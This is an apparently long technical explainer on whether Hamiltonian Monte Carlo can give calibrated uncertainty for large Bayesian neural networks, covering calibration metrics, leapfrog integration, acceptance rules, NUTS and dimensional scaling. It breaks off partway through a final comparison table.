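# Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for large neural networks: can it deliver calibrated uncertainty?

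## Posteriors over network weights and what calibration means

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws samples from a probability distribution by simulating a particle moving under the distribution's gradient. Radford Neal applied it to neural networks in 1995. A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, and ordinary training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the training data well. Many other settings usually fit about as well but can give different predictions on new inputs. HMC samples such settings, and the spread of their predictions serves as a measure of uncertainty. Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, and researchers disagree about whether HMC can work at that size and, if it can, whether its uncertainty estimates would be trustworthy.

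An AI system with trustworthy uncertainty can abstain or defer to a person when it is likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that passes low-confidence cases to doctors. The system can also flag inputs unlike anything in its training data, so that someone can check them before it acts.

### From one set of weights to a distribution

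A Bayesian neural network is a network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Write $w$ for all the weights together and $D$ for the training data. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data arrive; a common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to the training labels. For a classifier it is the product, over the training examples, of the probability the network put on the correct class. Bayes' rule turns the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights after the data have come in:

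$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, the Bayesian network takes the predictions of all possible weight settings and averages them in proportion to their posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw.$$

This is the Bayesian model average. Neither integral has a closed form for a neural network, and a construction by Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, makes it easy to see where the formula breaks down. Take a network that predicts a number. Its last layer forms a weighted sum of features, and the inner layers compute those features from the input. If the inner weights are fixed, the features are fixed too, and what remains is linear regression: with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the prediction is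 a Gaussian whose mean and variance follow from matrix algebra. Now let the inner weights take any of $J$ values $\Theta_1, \dots, \Theta_J$. The prediction becomes a mixture of $J$ Gaussians,

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} P(\Theta_j \mid D)\; p(y \mid x, D, \Theta_j),$$

in which a candidate counts for more the better its features explain the training labels. Under a continuous prior the sum turns into an integral over every possible setting of the inner weights. These enter through layer upon layer of nonlinear functions, and no formula covers that.

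Brute force is also infeasible, because a grid with ten values per weight has $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ points for a network of a million weights. A single good setting may dominate enough that the rest can be ignored, but this depends on the network and the data. Fisher and Marzouk tried 200,000 random candidates for the inner weights of small two-layer networks. With ten-dimensional inputs, up to 98% of the candidates contributed significantly at several of the network and data sizes they tried. With higher-dimensional inputs and about as many training examples as last-layer features, often only one candidate mattered.

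Sampling gets around the integral. Given $M$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_M$ drawn from the posterior, the average of their predictions approximates the Bayesian model average:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_m).$$

If the draws are independent, the error of this average shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$ however many weights the network has, so the difficulty is obtaining such draws.

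A deep ensemble produces an average of the same form with less compute. It consists of several networks, commonly five, that engineers train separately from different random starting weights and whose predictions they average. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, so it is the natural comparison for any sampler. Training moves each member towards weights that fit the data well, but unlike posterior sampling, it does not make the number of members in a region proportional to that region's posterior probability. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, therefore accept deep ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

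### Uncertainty about the weights and noise in the data

A prediction of 50% can mean that the outcome is close to a coin toss, or that the model has not seen enough data to tell. The literature calls noise in the data aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the weights epistemic uncertainty. Posterior samples offer a way to separate them. With $H$ for entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is,

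$$\underbrace{H\big(p(y \mid x, D)\big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w \mid D}\, H\big(p(y \mid x, w)\big)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{weights}}.$$

The last term, the mutual information between label and weights, is large when the sampled networks are individually confident but disagree. Suppose every sampled network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for one image, while for another image half of them give 0.99 and half give 0.01. For both images, the Bayesian model average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. For the first image, all of that entropy is noise. For the second, the networks' average entropy is only 0.08 bits, and the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement, which more training data might resolve.

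Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the split depends on the model class and the features. Variation that appears to be noise when a model has few inputs may be predictable when it has more. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the disagreement term is only an estimate of how much uncertainty further data would remove, and that it can be far off. Neither problem affects the usual tests of calibration, which score the averaged prediction and not how its uncertainty is divided.

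### Measuring calibration

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out right. For a classifier with predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and confidence $\hat{P}$, the probability it gives that class, Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ between 0 and 1}.$$

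No finite test set contains enough predictions at exactly $p = 0.8137$ to check this, so researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against the confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and an overconfident one falls below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ predictions:

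$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{\lvert B_m \rvert}{n}\,\big\lvert \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big\rvert.$$

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.9 and gets 80 right, then makes 100 at confidence 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the upper bin and zero in the lower. Each bin holds half the predictions, so the ECE is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.05$.

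A model can have a very low ECE and still be useless. In the example, 140 of the 200 predictions are right, so a model that assigned confidence 0.7 to all of them would have an ECE of zero, but its confidences would not show which predictions to pass to a person. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) makes the same observation about a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day.

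Two other measures catch the problem. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0; lower is better. (With many classes one adds up the squared differences over the classes.) The log predictive density is the average log probability that the model gave to the true answers on held-out data; higher is better. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. Here are the scores for the event "this prediction is right", along with those of a model that corrects its 0.9 to 0.8:

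| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | Mean log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.205 | −0.609 |
| 0.7 throughout | 0 | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.200 | −0.587 |

The overconfident model narrowly beats the uninformative one on both proper scores. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) avoids relying on ECE alone by reporting it alongside accuracy and log-likelihood when evaluating HMC.

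Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the Brier score as miscalibration minus discrimination (how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely events) plus a term that depends only on the base rate. For the first row of the table, this is 0.005 − 0.010 + 0.210. Resin then applies the split to a published method for repairing the calibration of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. Averaged over seven networks, the repair cut the miscalibration term to less than a tenth of its value, but it also lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3% and more than doubled the Brier score. Conversely, a proper score can improve through better accuracy alone, without any improvement in calibration.

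Guo and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of 2017 were overconfident, and that temperature scaling corrected this well on most data sets. Temperature scaling takes very little computation, since it only divides the network's raw outputs by one number chosen on held-out data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks were both accurate and well calibrated without any correction. A computationally demanding sampler therefore has little room to improve calibration on data that resemble the training data. The case for using one is stronger when the inputs change, because a rescaled network can then stay confidently wrong, as Gillis and Trappenberg warn.

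### When a Bayesian prediction is calibrated

The hope that posterior sampling gives calibrated predictions rests on a theorem with a short proof. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the manual for the Bayesian statistics program Stan, sets it out. If true weights $w^*$ are drawn from the prior and a network with those weights generates data $D$, then the pair $(w^*, D)$ is a draw from the joint distribution $p(w, D) = p(D)\,p(w \mid D)$. Given the data, the true weights are therefore a draw from the posterior, just like the draws of a perfect sampler. It follows that a 90% posterior interval contains the true value 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, events to which the Bayesian model average gives probability 0.8 happen 80% of the time.

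The calibration guarantee holds on average over parameter values drawn from the prior. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a small model. An unknown number $\theta$ comes from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an observation $y$ equals $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. After one observation, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean $y/2$ and standard deviation 0.71, so the 95% interval is $y/2 \pm 1.39$. Over many draws of $\theta$, this interval covers the true value 95% of the time, but coverage is 99% when $\theta = 0$ and only 41% when $\theta = 3$. Values as far from 0 as 3 are rare under the prior, so the average is still 95%.

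Coverage can fail because the computation is faulty or because the model is wrong. When Cai and colleagues shrink the posterior's standard deviation by a factor of three to imitate a faulty computation, a nominal 95% interval covers the truth about 49% of the time. If the computation is exact but $\theta$ comes from a Gaussian three times as wide as the analyst assumed, coverage falls to about 62%. More sampling won't raise it, because the interval is already exact for the wrong model. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) regard this mismatch as a key weakness of Bayesian practice, since analysts rarely know the process that generated the true parameters.

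This assumption is implausible for a neural network. It means that the data set's labels came from a network with random Gaussian weights, and nobody believes that photographs or medical records arose that way. Dawid offers a weaker condition. If the model contains the true distribution and the data can determine the model's parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, and the forecasts become calibrated. Large networks may not meet this condition either, because they often have more weights than training examples. When Fisher and Marzouk used a prior over inner weights that all fit the training data equally well, the spread of the predictions did not narrow as the network and data set grew in proportion. They conclude that the full Bayesian prediction "may be poorly calibrated".

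If the model does not contain the true data distribution, even its best-fitting parameters are miscalibrated. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that sharpening or flattening the posterior by raising the likelihood to a power does not fix this, at least in moderately large samples. The proof's assumptions exclude Bayesian neural networks, however. Detecting the miscalibration requires held-out data, because the posterior itself gives no sign of it. By Dawid's theorem, a forecaster who obeys the laws of probability must be certain of being calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far.

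Using HMC for a large network therefore raises two questions: whether a sampler can draw from the posterior at all with millions or billions of weights, and whether the architecture, prior and likelihood are close enough to the truth for that posterior to be calibrated. A good answer to one question is not evidence about the other. A poor sampler may score well because its errors happen to offset the model's, and Izmailov and colleagues caution that strong benchmark results do not imply an accurate Bayesian model average.

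### Sampling with Markov chains

HMC is a Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm. A chain is a sequence of weight settings in which a random rule produces each setting from the one before. The designer picks a rule that has the posterior as its stationary distribution, meaning that if the current setting is a draw from the posterior, so is the next. Under mild conditions, the distribution of the chain's settings then approaches the posterior from any starting point. The rule needs only the ratio of posterior densities at two settings, or the gradient of the log density, and the intractable $p(D)$ drops out of both.

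"Approaches" can take a long time. The early part of a chain still reflects where it started, and practitioners discard it as burn-in. After that the concern is mixing, how quickly the chain moves through the whole distribution. Successive samples resemble each other, so $N$ of them carry less information than $N$ independent draws. The effective sample size expresses the loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + 2\sum_{k \ge 1} \rho_k},$$

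where $\rho_k$ is the correlation between samples $k$ steps apart. If neighbouring samples correlate at 0.9 and the correlation decays geometrically, the denominator is 19, and 1,000 samples are worth about 53.

An effective sample size computed from one chain doesn't account for regions the chain never visited, so it can be high even when the chain is stuck in one of several separated regions of the posterior. The usual precaution is to compare several chains started from different points. This comparison is harder for neural networks, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Two chains can therefore be in different parts of weight space, the set of possible weights, but in the same part of function space, the set of input-output functions those weights produce. Izmailov and colleagues care mostly about mixing in function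 space, since predictions depend only on the function.

The simplest rule proposes a small random step and accepts or rejects it based on the ratio of the new density to the old one. With millions of weights, almost any random step of useful length lands where the density is far lower, so the steps must be tiny and the chain barely moves. HMC uses the gradient to move a long way between samples.

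## How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws a sample

Duane, Kennedy, Pendleton and Roweth introduced the algorithm in 1987 as Hybrid Monte Carlo. They used it to simulate quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the forces inside protons and neutrons. According to Neal's *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (2011), it united two older ways of simulating molecules, one based on random accept-or-reject moves and the other on deterministic motion. Its use in statistics began when Neal applied it to neural networks in his thesis, which became a book in 1996. *A Conceptual Introduction to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Betancourt, 2017) traces the present name to a 2003 textbook by David MacKay.

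One iteration turns the current weights into the next sample in three stages:

1. Draw a random momentum for every weight.
2. Simulate the motion of a particle that starts at the current weights with that momentum.
3. Accept the end point as the next sample, or reject it and count the current weights again.

### Energy and momentum

The particle moves over a landscape whose height is the potential energy, minus the log of the posterior density up to a constant:

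$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w).$$

The missing constant, $\log p(D)$, again drops out. For a classifier, the first term is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training set. A Gaussian prior with standard deviation $\alpha$ adds $\lVert w \rVert^2 / 2\alpha^2$, the weight-decay penalty. So $U$ is an ordinary training loss, and backpropagation computes its gradient.

Each weight also gets a momentum $m_i$ from a standard Gaussian. The kinetic energy is $K(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i m_i^2$, and the total energy, or Hamiltonian, is $H(w, m) = U(w) + K(m)$. HMC samples weights and momenta together from the density

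$$p(w, m) \propto e^{-H(w,m)} = e^{-U(w)}\, e^{-K(m)}.$$

Because the joint density is a product, the weights and momenta are independent, and discarding the momenta leaves draws from the posterior. The weights and momenta evolve according to Hamilton's equations, $dw/dt = m$ and $dm/dt = -\nabla U(w)$. Neal compares this motion to that of a frictionless puck on an uneven surface, which speeds up downhill and slows down as it climbs.

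With friction, the puck would settle at the bottom, roughly as ordinary training does. A sampler should spend almost no time there, and Betancourt explains why geometrically. If we divide each axis into three equal segments, with the point of highest density in the middle one, the central cell has 1/3 of the volume in one dimension, 1/9 in two and 1/27 in three. With many weights, practically all the volume is outside that cell. Density falls with distance from the peak while volume grows, so nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell where the two balance, called the typical set. For a standard Gaussian over a million weights, $U$ at a typical draw is about 500,000 above its minimum, give or take 700.

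A new momentum vector for a million weights also has a kinetic energy of about 500,000, enough to lift the particle from the bottom into the shell. The exact motion conserves $H$, so only drawing a new momentum changes its value. Neal points out that without these draws, $U$ could never rise above the initial value of $H$.

The small change in energy from each momentum draw can be a bottleneck when the prior's variance is unknown. In Neal's example, one variance governs 1,000 weights and ranges over a factor of four. The potential energy then has a standard deviation of about 200, but a new momentum draw shifts it by only about 11.2. Since the energy does a random walk, the chain needs roughly $(200/11.2)^2 \approx 319$ iterations to reach an independent point. Neal updated the variances in a separate step, which is easier but not necessarily faster. Izmailov and colleagues don't have this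 problem in their experiments because they fix the prior variance in advance.

### Simulating the motion

A neural network's equations of motion have no exact solution, so a program follows them in small steps. The leapfrog method updates the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step and the momentum by another half step. With step size $\varepsilon$:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_{\text{half}} &= m - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\nabla U(w) \\
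w_{\text{new}} &= w + \varepsilon\, m_{\text{half}} \\
m_{\text{new}} &= m_{\text{half}} - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\nabla U(w_{\text{new}})
\end{aligned}$$

The gradient at $w_{\text{new}}$ serves again at the start of the next step, so each leapfrog step costs about one gradient.

For a single weight whose posterior is a standard Gaussian, $U(w) = w^2/2$ and the gradient is $w$. Suppose the weight starts at $w = 1$, with the momentum $m$ set to 0 for simplicity, and the step size is 0.5. The first half step changes the momentum to $-0.25$. The weight then moves to $1 - 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.875$, and the second half step changes the momentum to $-0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.875 = -0.469$. The exact motion is a circle, $w = \cos t$ and $m = -\sin t$, which reaches 0.878 and $-0.479$ at $t = 0.5$. The leapfrog step changes the energy from 0.5 to 0.493.

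Euler's method, the textbook way to solve such equations, computes both changes from the old values. In this example it multiplies the energy by $1 + \varepsilon^2$ at every step. Neal ran it for 20 steps of size 0.3, which increased the energy 5.6-fold, and the trajectory spiralled away from the circle. The leapfrog trajectory with the same step size was indistinguishable from the circle in his plot.

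### The acceptance step

Because the simulation is inexact, HMC treats the end of the trajectory as a proposal and accepts it with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ \exp(H_{\text{old}} - H_{\text{new}})\big),$$

where $H_{\text{old}}$ is the energy just after the momentum draw and $H_{\text{new}}$ is the energy at the end. In the example the energy fell slightly, so acceptance is certain. With a step size of 2.5, the same three updates give $w = -2.125$, $m = 1.406$ and an energy of 3.25. The acceptance probability is then $\exp(0.5 - 3.25)$, about 6%.

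The pseudocode in the appendix of Izmailov and colleagues misprints the acceptance rule. It uses a ratio of log densities instead of the exponential of their difference, and it halves only one of the two kinetic terms. For the step of size 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.61 instead of 1. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) gives the correct version.

To see why the rule works, suppose the current weights and momenta are a draw from $p(w, m)$. Replacing the momenta with a new Gaussian draw preserves that distribution, because the momenta are independent of the weights. For the trajectory, let $A$ be a small region in the joint space of weights and momenta, and let $B$ be the region it reaches after $L$ leapfrog steps, once the momenta are negated.

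Leapfrog is reversible: the same procedure started in $B$ leads back to $A$, because the half-full-half pattern of updates is symmetric in time. (In practice programs can skip the sign reversal, since $K$ is the same for $m$ and $-m$ and the next iteration draws a new momentum anyway.) Leapfrog also preserves volume. Each update shifts either the weights or the momenta by an amount that depends only on the other. This slants a region without changing its volume, as when someone pushes a deck of cards sideways. So $A$ and $B$ have the same volume $V$, and the probability of being in $A$ and moving to $B$ is proportional to

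$$V e^{-H_A} \min\big(1, e^{H_A - H_B}\big) = V \min\big(e^{-H_A}, e^{-H_B}\big).$$

Swapping $A$ and $B$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so as much probability flows from $A$ to $B$ as from $B$ to $A$, and the distribution does not change. If the simulation changed the volume of regions, the rule would need a correction factor, the determinant of a matrix with two rows for every weight. Computing that determinant would generally be infeasible for a large network.

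The proof does not require the simulation to be accurate. In *Sampling the Funnel* (2026), Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida stress that the acceptance step keeps the target distribution unchanged at any step size, and that numerical error only affects how often the chain accepts a proposal.

The Gaussian example shows what would go wrong without the acceptance step. Leapfrog does not follow the circle exactly but stays on a nearby ellipse,

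$$m^2 + \Big(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}\Big) w^2 = \text{constant}.$$

A chain that accepted every end point would sample a Gaussian with variance $1/(1 - \varepsilon^2/4)$ instead of 1. The variance would be 1.07 for a step size of 0.5 and 1.33 for a step size of 1, and running the chain longer would not remove the error. Long trajectories remain acceptable because the simulated points stay on the ellipse. At a step size of 0.5, the energy in the example oscillates between 0.469 and 0.5 however many steps the simulation takes. Neal notes that the energy error also stays bounded for many distributions more complex than Gaussians, though not for all.

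Izmailov and colleagues measured the effect of step size on a 20-layer image classifier. They ran 50 iterations at each of four step sizes with the acceptance step switched off, and recorded the probability that it would have accepted a proposal.

| Step size | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of the averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
| 0.00005 | 46.3% | −0.341 |
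| 0.0001 | 22.2% | −0.341 |
| 0.0005 | 12.5% | −0.895 |

Predictions were hardly worse at step sizes up to 0.0001, although the acceptance step would have rejected more than three quarters of the proposals at 0.0001. They were much worse at 0.0005. A low acceptance rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the step-size error affects predictions, but it wastes computation because each rejection discards the gradients computed for a whole trajectory.

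### How large the steps can be

For the standard Gaussian, one leapfrog step is multiplication by a matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_{\text{new}} \\ m_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 - \varepsilon^2/2 & \varepsilon \\ -\varepsilon + \varepsilon^3/4 & 1 - \varepsilon^2/2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} w \\ m \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix for one leapfrog step has determinant 1 and its diagonal adds up to $2 - \varepsilon^2$, so its eigenvalues solve $\lambda^2 - (2 - \varepsilon^2)\lambda + 1 = 0$. The discriminant, $\varepsilon^2(\varepsilon^2 - 4)$, is negative when $\varepsilon$ is below 2. The eigenvalues are then complex numbers of absolute value 1, and the particle circulates indefinitely. Above $\varepsilon = 2$ the eigenvalues are real and one of them exceeds 1 in absolute value, so the particle moves ever farther away. At $\varepsilon = 2.5$, for example, the eigenvalues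 are $-4$ and $-0.25$, and a second step raises the energy from 3.25 to 50, which reduces the acceptance probability to about $3 \times 10^{-22}$.

For a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the simulation becomes unstable when the step size exceeds $2\sigma$. When the posterior has many directions, the narrowest one limits the step size for all of them. In Neal's example, two variables each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their joint distribution is a ridge with a standard deviation of 0.22 across, so the simulation becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.45. The number of steps needed to cross the widest direction is proportional to the ratio of the largest to the smallest standard deviation. The step size also has to shrink somewhat as the number of weights grows.

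A random walk explores more slowly than HMC because the distance it covers grows only with the square root of the number of steps. Neal compared the two methods on a Gaussian with 100 independent variables and standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. HMC used 150 leapfrog steps of about 0.013 per sample and rejected 13% of its proposals. A random walk with the same computation time rejected 75%, and its errors in the estimated means were roughly ten times larger for most variables.

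A step size that is too large in only part of the posterior is more dangerous than one that is too large everywhere, because it is harder to notice. If the posterior is wide in one region and narrow in another, a step size that works in the wide region may be unstable in the narrow one. The chain may then never enter the narrow region, even if it contains much of the probability. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida warn that such a chain can look well mixed in the usual plots. Neal suggests drawing the step size at random at the start of each trajectory, so that it is occasionally small enough. This does not help the chain cross high-energy barriers between regions, a problem to which Neal considers HMC as vulnerable as other samplers that make local moves.

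### How long a trajectory should be

A short trajectory ends close to where it began, and a long one can double back. For a Gaussian the best length has an exact answer. If a weight has mean 0 and standard deviation $\alpha$, then $U(w) = w^2/2\alpha^2$, and the equations of motion are those of a harmonic oscillator such as a mass on a spring. From $w_0$ and $m_0$, the solution is

$$w(t) = w_0 \cos(t/\alpha) + \alpha\, m_0 \sin(t/\alpha).$$

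The period is $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, at $t = \pi\alpha/2$, the cosine is 0 and the sine is 1, so $w = \alpha m_0$. Since $m_0$ is a standard Gaussian draw, $w$ is an exact draw from the target, independent of the starting point $w_0$. After half a period the weight is at $-w_0$, and after a full period it is back at $w_0$, whatever the initial momentum was.

Izmailov and colleagues turn this into a rule for neural networks by setting the trajectory length to

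$$\tau = \frac{\pi\, \alpha_{\text{prior}}}{2},$$

with the prior's standard deviation in place of the posterior's, which is unknown. Dividing by the step size gives the number of leapfrog steps. In a small regression problem with a prior standard deviation of 0.1 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, the rule gives 15,708 steps per sample. They argue that in large networks the prior mostly sets the posterior's scale, and their samples support this: most weights had a posterior standard deviation close to the prior's, and a few had a much larger one. When they varied the length, longer trajectories improved accuracy and log-likelihood. The ECE was low throughout.

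However, that check considers each weight separately. The data can tightly constrain a combination of weights while leaving each weight free to vary, just as each variable in Neal's correlated pair has a wide distribution although the ridge is narrow. The prior for their image classifier had a standard deviation of 0.45, which by itself would allow steps of nearly 0.9, yet they used steps of $10^{-5}$. The posterior is therefore probably far narrower than the prior in some directions.

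In a narrow direction, the particle goes round many times during one trajectory, which is harmless unless it completes a whole number of half turns. In Neal's 100-variable example, with 150 steps of exactly 0.013, variables with standard deviations near 0.31 made a full turn and those near 0.62 made a half turn, so their absolute values barely changed from sample to sample. Varying the step size by up to 20% in either direction fixed this.

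### Mass matrices and the No-U-Turn Sampler

Giving the weights different masses can compensate for unequal scales. If momentum $m_i$ has variance $\mu_i$ instead of 1, its kinetic energy is $m_i^2/(2\mu_i)$ and weight $i$ moves with velocity $m_i/\mu_i$. Setting $\mu_i = 1/s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is the posterior standard deviation of weight $i$, gives independent Gaussian weights the same period, so one step size and one trajectory length suit them all. A separate step size for each weight, proportional to $s_i$, has the same effect.

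More generally, the momenta can have a full covariance matrix, called the mass matrix. For a Gaussian posterior, the ideal mass matrix is the inverse of the posterior covariance. With a million weights this matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so large networks can only use a diagonal one, which ignores correlations. A diagonal matrix would not help with Neal's correlated pair, because both variables already have standard deviation 1. Methods that adapt the matrix to the particle's position can handle changing scales, but according to Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida, the computation per evaluation grows as the cube of the number of parameters unless the problem has special structure.

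Neal chose step sizes for neural networks from the current prior variances. For example, the weights leading out of a hidden unit determine how sensitive the likelihood is to the weights leading into it. The prior variances must stay fixed during a trajectory, because otherwise the reversed trajectory would use different step sizes and miss its starting point, and the proof of correctness would fail. Izmailov and colleagues instead give every momentum a variance of 1.

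The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) of Hoffman and Gelman chooses the trajectory length automatically. The particle is moving away from its starting point $w_0$ as long as $(w - w_0) \cdot m$ is positive, since this is the rate of change of half the squared distance. Stopping as soon as it turns negative would break reversibility, because a trajectory run backwards from the end point might stop somewhere else. NUTS therefore extends the trajectory in both directions:

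1. Draw the momentum, then draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and $e^{-H}$ at the current state.
2. Pick forwards or backwards in time at random and take one leapfrog step. Pick again and take two steps, then four, then eight, each time extending the trajectory at the chosen end.
3. Stop when the two ends of the trajectory, or of one of the sections that the doubling created, begin to approach each other. Stop as well if the energy error becomes enormous.
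4. Pick the next sample at random from the visited states where $e^{-H}$ is at least the threshold. Leave out any state from which the same doubling procedure could not have produced the same trajectory.

The threshold replaces the acceptance step, and the exclusion in the last stage restores reversibility. If a U-turn occurs inside the newest section, NUTS discards that whole section, wasting the gradients computed for it. Hoffman and Gelman also adjust the step size during burn-in until the acceptance rate reaches a target. In their tests, NUTS was at least as efficient as carefully tuned HMC, and it became the standard method in Stan.

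NUTS is less convenient for a large network because even its memory-saving version stores several copies of all weights and momenta, and the number of copies grows with the number of doublings. Its branching also makes it awkward to run many chains in parallel on one processor. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida describe a successor, ChEES-HMC, which drops the branching and learns a trajectory length from a group of chains. Izmailov and colleagues use the fixed quarter-turn length.

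### What HMC needs from a network

HMC needs continuous weights and a density with a gradient. ReLU activations output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. A network that uses them technically meets the requirement, because its gradient is undefined only at the kinks, which have probability zero. But the gradient jumps at each kink, and leapfrog is accurate only where the gradient changes smoothly. Izmailov and colleagues replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, and found that HMC accepted more proposals while the network performed about as well.

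The gradient also has to be deterministic. HMC is reversible only if the same weights always give the same gradient, so it computes the gradient on the full training set at every leapfrog step. Mini-batch gradients are noisy and disturb the energy balance that the acceptance step depends on. Random data augmentation, which crops or flips the training images differently each time, has the same effect. It also leaves the model without a clear likelihood, because the loss averages over altered copies of each image, and Izmailov and colleagues trained without it.

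Batch normalization causes a different problem. It rescales a network's internal signals by their mean and variance over a batch of examples, so the prediction for one image depends on the other images in the batch, and the likelihood is no longer a simple product over training examples. Izmailov and colleagues instead used filter response normalization, which treats each input separately. Image classifiers commonly use ReLU, batch normalization and augmentation, so the network that HMC samples often differs slightly from the one engineers would deploy.

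Finally, the arithmetic must be precise enough. The acceptance step depends on energy differences of about 1, but the energies are huge. With a million weights, the kinetic energy is about 500,000, and neighbouring single-precision numbers of that size are 0.03 apart. With a hundred million weights, they are 4 apart, so rounding error would exceed the difference unless the program uses double precision or sums the energy changes weight by weight. Izmailov and colleagues needed double precision when they sampled sharpened versions of a posterior, raised to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1, which multiplies the potential energy by $1/T$. Their main hardware, Google's TPU chips, did not support double precision, so they moved these runs to graphics processors.

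## Theory of cost and posterior shape as networks grow

HMC accepts or rejects a trajectory as a whole, so the acceptance probability depends on the energy error summed over all $d$ weights. This error grows with the network, so the step size has to shrink to compensate. *Optimal tuning of the Hybrid Monte-Carlo Algorithm* (Beskos, Pillai and colleagues, 2010) calculates how much it has to shrink in the simplest case, where the weights are independent and identically distributed.

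### Energy error in many dimensions

For standard Gaussian weights the calculation is short. Leapfrog keeps each weight and its momentum on the ellipse $m^2 + (1 - \varepsilon^2/4)\,w^2 = \text{constant}$, so the energy $(w^2 + m^2)/2$ changes only by the change in $\varepsilon^2 w^2/8$. A quarter turn takes the weight from $w_0$ to about $m_0$, which gives an error of

$$\Delta H \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8}\,\big(m_0^2 - w_0^2\big).$$

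Once the chain has reached its target, $w_0$ and $m_0$ are independent standard Gaussian draws, and the error for one weight has variance $\varepsilon^4/16$. Its mean is zero to this order, but the exact mean is slightly positive. The sum over many weights is close to Gaussian, with variance $d\varepsilon^4/16$. Leapfrog preserves volume, so the average of $\exp(-\Delta H)$ must be exactly 1, which for a Gaussian error requires a mean of half the variance, or $d\varepsilon^4/32$. Both the mean and the variance of the sum stay constant as $d$ grows if $\varepsilon$ shrinks as $d^{-1/4}$.

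Beskos and colleagues prove this scaling for a broad class of distributions. For the Gaussian quarter turn, their formula gives an average acceptance probability of $2\Phi(-\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}/8)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Larger steps reduce the computation per trajectory but cause more rejections. Efficiency is highest at an acceptance rate of 65.1%, whatever the distribution of the individual weights, and is only 8% lower at a rate of 80%. *Geometric integrators and the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo method* (2017) therefore recommends enlarging the step when the observed rate is well above 65% and reducing it when the rate is well below. By that standard, the smallest step size that Izmailov and colleagues tried on their image classifier was about right, with a rate of 72%.

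The natural competitors to HMC are the random walk and the Langevin sampler, which is HMC with one leapfrog step per momentum draw. Fernandez-de-Retana and Almeida compare the total work of the three samplers, assuming that each density or gradient evaluation takes work proportional to $d$. The last two columns apply their formulas to a million-fold increase from $10^5$ to $10^{11}$ weights.

| Sampler | Evaluations per move across the distribution | Total work | Growth in evaluations | Growth in total work |
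|---|---|---|---|---|
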